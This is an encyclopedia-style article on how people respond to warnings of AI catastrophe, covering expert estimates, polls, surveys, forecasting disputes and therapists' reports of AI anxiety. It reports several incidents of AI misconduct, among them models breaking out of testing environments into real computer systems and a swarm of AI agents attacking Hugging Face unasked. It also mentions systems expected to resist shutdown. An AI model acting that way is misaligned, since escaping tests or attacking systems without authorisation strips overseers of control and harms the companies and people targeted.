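# Psychological responses to the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI

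## The warnings, and the different ways of responding to them

Psychological responses to AI risk are what people believe, feel and choose to do when warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or disempower humanity. Some change career or join a campaign. Others lose sleep, feel unconcerned, or think the warning is advertising. Calm responses need explaining as much as alarmed ones. Researchers can draw on earlier work about nuclear war and climate change, and they can study how people react without first settling how likely the catastrophe is.

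The warnings are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Several companies hope to make AI that matches human reasoning in most fields, and then superintelligence, which would surpass human reasoning. New Humanist, a British magazine, traces the fear of such systems to two ideas. Misalignment means that a system's goals may diverge from those of people. Instrumental convergence means that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles, and humans could be both a resource and an obstacle. Together, these ideas lead to the scenario in which people lose control of AI. A separate danger is misuse, in which people use a capable system for a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. The worst result of either would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people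 survive but never again decide anything important.

The people giving these warnings include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as well as the heads of some of the companies building the systems. Many more belong to the AI safety community, which works on preventing AI catastrophe. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and with the rationalists, a mostly online movement devoted to better reasoning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun disagrees and thinks the danger is smaller than that of an asteroid strike. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects more to the framing of the debate than to any estimate of the risk. He thinks the industry has set the terms, drawing on old tales about intelligent machines and a myth of its own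 genius. Other critics say that talk of doomsday distracts from existing harms, such as job losses.

### From 2023 to the autumn of 2026

Specialists had voiced such fears for years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence asking the world to rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found the gravest risks hard to speak about and that a short text might make it easier. The sentence gave no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 90 per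 cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed less doubt. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to a full statement of its thesis.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. At the end of July, more than 1,000 technology workers asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling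 with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, and his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both men were talking about future systems rather than the models then in use. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* (International Business Times Australia)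 reports that Coxon said on CNN that the existing models carried no risk of extinction. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Ball points out that none of this was new, and wonders why it made such an impression. He suspects that unease had been growing and this was the last straw. Who gave the warning probably mattered too. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* relays an Axios interview in which Coxon said he had nothing to gain from talking Anthropic up, because he had been there for four months, two months short of when his shares would vest. That is a fair reply to sceptics who think such warnings are a way of making AI products seem all-powerful, but it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate. In the same interview he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, and that he was concerned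 about what the pressure to race would do later.

The following weekend Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among democracies, then a global effort, and said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting. Altman agreed. Elon Musk also endorsed the call but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, added that research itself was unlikely to slow.

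By then therapists were hearing about it. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), two therapists who treat anxiety said more of their clients were anxious about AI, and Coleman's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026) described the same trend in October. When the psychotherapist Rachel Wood asked a workshop of colleagues in Oregon whether clients raised existential worries about AI, about half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*. Clients seldom worried only about extinction. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, says in Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) that most distress over AI concerns more immediate things, and that job loss is the most widespread.

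### A probability, a value, a feeling, an act

"She is worried about AI" can mean that she thinks catastrophe is likely, that she thinks it would be terrible, that she feels afraid, or that she is doing something about it. People often confuse these meanings, but one can easily be true without the others.

A person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom). People often quote it with no date or definition attached, which makes the figures hard to compare. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert said 5 per cent, but that was for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years if superintelligence arrives. Hinton's 10 per cent covers 30 years and assumes no strong regulation. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which need not mean that everybody dies. Hubinger's figure is for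 the death of all humans within ten years. These four estimates therefore can't be ranked from calm to alarmed. Figures can also be attributed to the wrong source, as in The Korea Times' report, whose opening summary credits Hubinger's personal estimate to Anthropic as a company.

How bad people think the outcome would be depends on their values. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no worthy successors. Two people could agree on the chance that humans die out and still disagree about how much would be lost if worthy machines carried on. People also disagree about what humanity would miss by not building the technology. Bostrom told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must sooner or later pass through superintelligence,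 and someone who believes that will consider even a safe world without it a poor outcome.

People's feelings don't reliably follow either judgement. Wood finds that her clients' anxiety is often linked to grief over how fast and irreversibly life is changing, and even someone who sees no risk of catastrophe can feel that grief.

Coxon and Hubinger are a useful comparison because they acted differently on similar beliefs. Both think AI could kill everyone and that the problem of controlling superintelligence is unsolved. Coxon even considers Anthropic's efforts genuine, but he left the industry while Hubinger stayed. Stanciuc attributes the difference to the argument that if a careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead. Coxon no longer found this a good enough reason to keep working in the industry, and Hubinger, on her reading, still does. The comparison is imperfect because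 Coxon's posts gave no percentage estimate of his own for the risk, and neither man's posts reveal much about how he feels from day to day.

### The vocabulary

Pessimism means expecting a bad outcome, and optimism means expecting a good one. Both are beliefs about likelihood rather than moods, so a pessimist can be cheerful.

Anxiety is sustained apprehension about an uncertain threat. It is a disorder only when it is excessive and impairs a person's life. Jenny Matthews, one of the therapists who spoke to CBS News, makes a similar distinction. She considers concern about AI reasonable and asks when it starts to take up most of a person's day.

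Despair is giving up on an outcome one values, with the sense that effort is pointless. In Asharq Al-Awsat's report, the sociologist Sherry Turkle describes something close to this. She compares the present mood to depression over climate change, because people feel that something is deeply wrong and suspect that no action would help.

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever anyone does. A fatalist may be contented, for example if they are sure that technology always works out in the end. Someone who thinks that only the *odds* are fixed is not strictly a fatalist, since either outcome could still happen, but in practice they have the same excuse for doing nothing. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls people who imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and he rejects the picture because the size of the risk depends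 on choices. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants Amodei to have far less power over those choices, but agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

Hope is wanting an outcome that one thinks is possible but not certain, and treating that possibility as a reason to act or plan. A pessimist can therefore have hope, even one who gives humanity only a one in four chance of surviving. Hope is related to but distinct from perceived efficacy, which is the belief that one's own actions, or those of one's group, can affect the outcome.

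The labels "doomer", for someone who expects AI catastrophe, and "accelerationist", for someone who wants AI built faster, need care because people use both as insults and also to describe themselves with pride. In an earlier essay, Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called the term a slur that lowers the standing of anyone more concerned than Amodei. By September, Amodei was protesting that critics accused him of doomerism.

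### Two people at 20 per cent

Suppose Ruth and Martin both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 per cent. Ruth campaigns for regulation and sleeps well. Martin has stopped planning ahead. He no longer pays into his pension, and he changes the subject when his partner mentions next year.

They share the same estimate, so it cannot explain why they respond differently. Nor does it explain much about either response on its own. At 20 per cent, there is still an 80 per cent chance of no catastrophe, in which case Martin will want the pension. The estimate might justify spending a little more now, but it hardly justifies giving up on next year. A one-in-five chance of losing everything would keep many people awake, but few of them would go out and campaign.

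Two people can also give the same figure while holding quite different beliefs. Amodei told CBS News that the chance of something bad is very low if companies build AI in the right way and very high if they build it in the wrong way. Suppose Ruth agrees, and puts the risk at 5 per cent if companies are careful and 50 per cent if they are not, with two chances in three that they will be careful. Her overall figure is then (2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 20%. If her campaign could ensure that companies were careful, it would cut the risk by 15 percentage points, to 5 per cent. Martin may believe that the risk is 20 per cent whether companies are careful or not. He and Ruth would give the same p(doom), and their difference in perceived efficacy would show only if somebody asked what would change it.

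That gives Ruth a reason to campaign, but it doesn't explain why Martin isn't saving for a pension, since people can think themselves powerless over a risk and still save for old age. Perhaps he expects the catastrophe within five years and she expects it within a century. Perhaps thinking about the future has become so unpleasant that he avoids it, which is anxiety, or he has given the future up, which is despair. Or his plans rested on a career he no longer believes in, and he has yet to do what psychologists call meaning-making, which is fitting a threatening fact into one's beliefs, goals and sense of purpose, or revising them to fit it. Ruth's good sleep also has several possible explanations. Campaigning may steady her, she may have a placid temperament, or she may feel very little when she pictures the deaths of billions. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called such reduced feeling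 in the face of mass death psychic numbing. As a rough test of Martin's reasons, if he came to put the risk at 5 per cent and still made no plans, his earlier estimate was not what had stopped him.

### Who the evidence is about

Researchers can describe the general public better than any other group, thanks to large, repeated polls. But in the best-known question, the Pew Research Center asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the half of Americans who now say "more concerned" may be thinking of their jobs rather than catastrophe. Therapists' reports describe the feelings more directly, but they are much weaker evidence of how common those feelings are. They cover only people who sought help, and a figure like "half the therapists at one workshop" can't be used to estimate a rate among the public.

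Evidence on safety workers comes largely from what they write about themselves in essays and posts, and people who are coping well have less reason to write. The feelings of laboratory staff are even harder to judge from outside. In NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language for the press. If he is right, public statements understate the fear inside the companies, but this is one man's account of private conversations. He also told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the "endgame" and of "crunch time". Those phrases come from an apocalyptic narrative, a story in which history nears a decisive end, with a cause, a cast of actors and an aftermath. The phrases alone are not enough to establish whether the people who use them feel dread, excitement or nothing much.

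Critics of the warnings mostly offer arguments and seldom describe how they came to be unworried. They say more about their opponents' motives. Ball, for example, writes that the industry has "groomed" the public to respond with awe. Motives could also explain why some people are unworried. Peter Thiel, who was among the first to warn that fear would lead to overregulation of AI, has investments in several AI companies.

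## How people form expectations about advanced AI, and why these persist

Nobody can work out the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, because there are none. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom) either. Each estimate reflects one person's view of how soon very capable systems will arrive, how hard they will be to align and how well governments will cope. People form those views from arguments, trends, the history of earlier technologies, striking incidents and the opinions of people they trust. Any of these can make an estimate too high or too low.

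### What people build an estimate from

An argument about AI risk usually has several steps, and how someone lays them out can change their estimate of the risk. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same chances, survival has about a 33 per cent chance and catastrophe 67 per cent. Someone who reasons the first way may underestimate the risk by forgetting other routes to disaster, while the second way may lead them to overestimate it by forgetting that people can recover from a failure.

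Newcomers to the subject seem to be the easiest to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an hour of talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment would be if companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60 per cent bracket to the 60–80 per cent bracket. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. But Soares was both an author and the speaker, the audience had chosen to attend an event with that title, and there was no comparable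 event with an optimistic speaker, who might have moved the same newcomers the other way.

People who ignore trends can be badly surprised. Kestin and Soares mention that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had predicted in 2021. The opposite mistake is to assume that a trend will continue. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts what was wrong with a text on AI risk. One replied that, by the same logic, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually give us transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics. A trend can also mislead people if it doesn't measure the right thing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the roughly fourfold gain in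 productivity that Anthropic's researchers reported from one of the company's models among the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but adds that the figure is probably too high.

Someone who compares AI with electricity or the internet will remember slow adoption and time to repair mistakes. The comparison may reassure them too much, because people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived. Someone who thinks instead of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived will expect a far worse outcome. That comparison can also mislead, because humans design and train AI systems, while those mammals had no such role in shaping humans.

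Most people don't have time to work through this themselves, so they have to choose someone who has and rely on them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe, which range from 0 per cent (LeCun) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky), with Hinton at about 50. In September 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." His two figures need not conflict, since only the second covers a set period, but they don't give people who trust him a single estimate to adopt.

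Several experts who agree don't always provide several independent pieces of evidence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that, after Coxon resigned, the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, of about 50 per cent with no time horizon, and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly of 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Readers could easily count these as independent confirmations, although the experts probably share many sources, and Hinton was endorsing a figure very like the one Hubinger gave that same week. Readers can make the same mistake in the other direction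 when they count LeCun and the people who agree with him.

People who ask a chatbot about the risk are unlikely to get an estimate independent of human ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The models learned from human writing, which very likely included reports of such surveys.

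### One break-in, two conclusions

A vivid incident can quickly change the mood of a debate. According to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, and within weeks the doomers were prominent again.

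How far such a report should move anyone depends on how much likelier it is in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that isn't. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the way to use it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Two hypothetical readers, Nadia and Tom, both start with a 5 per cent probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then read a report of a break-in by AI agents. Nadia thinks such a report is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her odds become 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 19), or about 14 per cent. Tom is impressed that people caught the agents. He thinks a break-in that somebody detects and makes public is slightly more likely in a world that is learning to control AI, so he multiplies his odds by 0.8. They become 0.8 to 19, or about 4 per cent.

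Nadia and Tom read the same report and followed the same rule. If they interpret two more reports as they did the first, Nadia's estimate will rise to 59 per cent and Tom's will fall below 3 per cent. Opinions can diverge this much without anyone being stupid or dishonest.

Each may still be making a mistake. Nadia should multiply again only if the later reports bring new evidence, and ten articles about the same break-in count as one piece of evidence. Tom should look at the details of the test, because its own supervisors didn't know what the agents were doing, so it gives little reason to trust detection.

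They can also check their ratios by asking what they would have concluded from a summer with no break-in. Suppose Nadia gave a break-in a 60 per cent chance in the doomed world and 20 per cent in the safe one. A quiet summer then has a 40 per cent chance in the first and 80 per cent in the second, a ratio of 0.5, which should lower her estimate to less than 3 per cent. Tom's 0.8 might come from chances of 40 and 50 per cent. A quiet summer then has a ratio of 60 to 50, or 1.2, and should raise his estimate to about 6 per cent. If Tom can't imagine worrying more after a quiet summer, or Nadia wouldn't have worried less, then the ratio that person gave for a break-in wasn't their real one.

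### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find out whether people who disagree about AI risk would agree if they talked for long enough. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. All of the worried participants were experts in the field, referred by the wider effective altruist community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

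| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

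The worried group lowered its estimate by 5 percentage points, and the sceptics barely changed theirs. Many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they heard during the project.

People put in many hours, so lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. The institute doesn't think misunderstanding explains it either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. That assessment may be a little generous. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the worried group opened its own summary by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left this out.

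Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would on average close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics cared much more about demonstrations of this kind than about theory. The break-in at Hugging Face demonstrated that several hundred agents could coordinate an attack, which is a different finding from the one the question described.

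The groups differed most about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both expected it this century, but their forecasts of when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried started from the example of species that died out when a cleverer one appeared. The worried also placed more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Another commenter suggested that they had little choice, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain, step by step, why it will come. A third agreed, but thought that relying on such arguments was still a problem for the worried, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

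The study shows that intelligent people can understand each other, spend weeks on the question and still barely change their views. It had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how wide the gap is among experts generally. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025, *Risk Analysis*) discusses the limits of the method.

### A tool or an agent

Field's survey suggests another reason why single arguments have so little effect: beliefs about AI come in groups. He emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 answers, mostly from academic researchers in machine learning. Those who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve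 themselves, and wanted more caution. Someone in the first group who comes to doubt that people could always switch AI off can still believe that a tool would have no reason to resist.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15 per cent thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it.

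He may be right, but worry could also lead people to read the research. Most of the safety researchers in his sample had come through the fellowship that supported his study. The link was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

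Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts. They included a sober excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't discuss extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. Together with the Harvard results, this suggests that arguments have most effect on people who don't yet have a settled idea of what AI is. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, though, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

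### What experts say now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest large set of risk estimates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both thought faster progress would be more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

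These are not quite estimates of existential catastrophe. They include the loss of a tenth of humanity, from which it might recover, but exclude a permanent loss of control in which nobody died. The panel also answered before news of the summer's break-ins.

In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published a survey, conducted in December 2024, of researchers' views on the risk of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. In the previous survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median was 5 per cent (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). A change in who answered could account for some of the rise, since only about 10 per cent of those invited to the later survey replied. Researchers at the leading AI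 companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a newer but much smaller poll, from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Someone can consistently hold both opinions, because a risk can be serious without being the most likely outcome.

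In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* explains, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of such outcomes within five years. Headlines that leave out the definition can make this result sound far worse than any of the figures above.

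### When the dates move

People's estimates of risk depend partly on when they expect powerful AI, and those dates have moved much earlier. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, researchers said 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024.

The wording of the question affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of every occupation, the forecast date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The gap was wider in the 2023 survey, at more than 69 years according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Some of the gap may be reasonable, since employers can keep people on after machines could replace them. But employers seem unlikely to keep paying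 for worse and more expensive work for half a century. It seems more likely that many respondents had not worked out a timetable beforehand and formed one when asked.

Two groups of forecasters can move in opposite directions when they are forecasting different events. Over 2025 and 2026, the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved later. In early 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved their own medians earlier. Anyone who followed only one of these forecasts would have come away with a clear impression of which way the evidence pointed. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a physical one, while the AI Futures forecasters pay most attention to when AI can take over the programming at an AI company. If robots improve slowly and programming systems improve fast, both changes could be right.

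### Hoping and fearing

Wishful thinking is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, and negativity bias is giving bad news more weight than equally informative good news. Either can affect both optimists and pessimists about AI. A safety researcher who wants their work to matter may overestimate the risk it addresses, and an accelerationist may give too much weight to signs that regulators will do serious damage.

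One commenter on the adversarial collaboration thought people worried about AI had more to gain from their belief. If they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising their risk estimate from 0.1 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. That is a reason to look for bias among the worried group, though superforecasters may also have a reputation for level-headedness to protect. In Field's survey, people in industry were much more likely than safety researchers to say that the risks are overstated. This may be because people come to believe what suits their jobs, but the result fits equally well with people choosing jobs that match what they already believed.

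To show that someone is biased, a critic must show that they treat similar evidence differently depending on whether they like it. Suppose Tom dismisses a company's alarming test results because the company benefits from seeming powerful, but accepts its reassuring results. He is applying a double standard, whatever the true risk is. Nadia would be too if she accepted the alarming results and dismissed the reassuring ones.

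People can make a similar error without being biased, because of what they get to read. The press reports a break-in by an AI agent but not a month in which agents work as intended. Even careful surveys can contribute. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted its spring questions to the harms of AI and planned to ask about the benefits in the next round, so anyone who read only the spring results would have missed the panel's views on the benefits.

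### Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study the effects of forecasts as well as whether they come true. A prediction that a technology will arrive soon attracts money and staff. Rivals start their own projects to avoid falling behind, the prediction becomes a target, and the technology may arrive sooner than it would have without the prediction.

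Optimistic forecasts of what AI will be able to do fit this pattern well. International Business Times Australia quotes Coxon as saying that people at Anthropic understand the dangers but are locked in a race to get there first. They would be unlikely to race if they didn't think advanced AI could be built. But predicting that AI will be safe doesn't make it safe, and if funders conclude that they needn't pay for safety research, the prediction becomes less likely to come true.

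Pessimistic forecasts also attract money and staff. Open Philanthropy's grant for the adversarial collaboration is a small example. If the resulting work reduces the danger, the forecasts will have helped prevent what they predicted. Some members of the 2026 panel expected something similar, predicting that smaller disasters would push governments to act before one could kill a tenth of humanity. But pessimism can also help bring about what people fear. People who are sure that somebody will build superintelligence regardless may decide that they had better build it first, which gives everyone else another competitor to fear.

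It is hard to measure how much any one forecast changed events, because investors and governments have other reasons for what they do, and money can't rescue an approach that doesn't work. But because forecasts may affect the outcome, it is also hard to say afterwards who was right. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, a sceptic can say the warnings were wrong, and a worried person can say they worked. Neither will have much reason to change their mind unless both wrote down beforehand what they expected with and without precautions.

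## Why widespread worry coexists with ordinary life

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of the whole sample named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

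If Americans meant what they said, tens of millions of them expect AI to end humanity but are occupied with other concerns. They may not quite believe it, or they may believe it and see no reason to live differently, which would itself need explaining.

### What the polls asked

More polls followed in the autumn, after Coxon's resignation, with very different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. On 21 October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll with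 the Washington Post and Ipsos in which only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

The 40-point gap comes mostly from the questions' wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent can truthfully say both that they are somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival and that the risk isn't high. The gap is too large for margins of error to explain, and opinion probably didn't collapse within a month.

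A single poll can produce the same spread. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey for Politico in which the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. The survey offered several levels of risk, so a journalist could report that 17, 37 or 63 per cent of Americans expect or fear the destruction of humanity, depending on the threshold they chose. The Blaze chose the lowest and wrote that more than half believed AI could wipe out humanity.

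| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Politico, in The Blaze |
| Very concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% | Politico, in The Blaze |
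| High risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC News |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, in The Blaze |

The polls hardly conflict when their answers are put in this order. Around a third of Americans seem to regard the danger as serious, with Democrats more worried than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But it may not be the same third in each poll, because "very concerned" describes a feeling and "high risk" an estimate.

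Many people worry more about humans misusing AI than about a system that escapes control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, also found that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that an even larger share worried about misuse.

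Broader questions produce larger majorities but are weaker evidence of worry about extinction. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but people can want that because of lesser problems, such as a chatbot behaving badly.

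### Agreeing with a pollster

Pollsters raise a subject that respondents may not have thought about for weeks, and respondents sacrifice nothing by answering either way. A belief guides action only if people think of it unprompted and it still matters to them when acting on it means giving up something else.

For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in 2022 whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 63 per cent agreed. In 2024 they asked a different group of 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The two groups answered two years apart, but the results most likely differ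 because the second group had to rank some issues below others. The Argument's question about the top two issues also forces people to choose, whereas ABC's lets them rate every risk as high.

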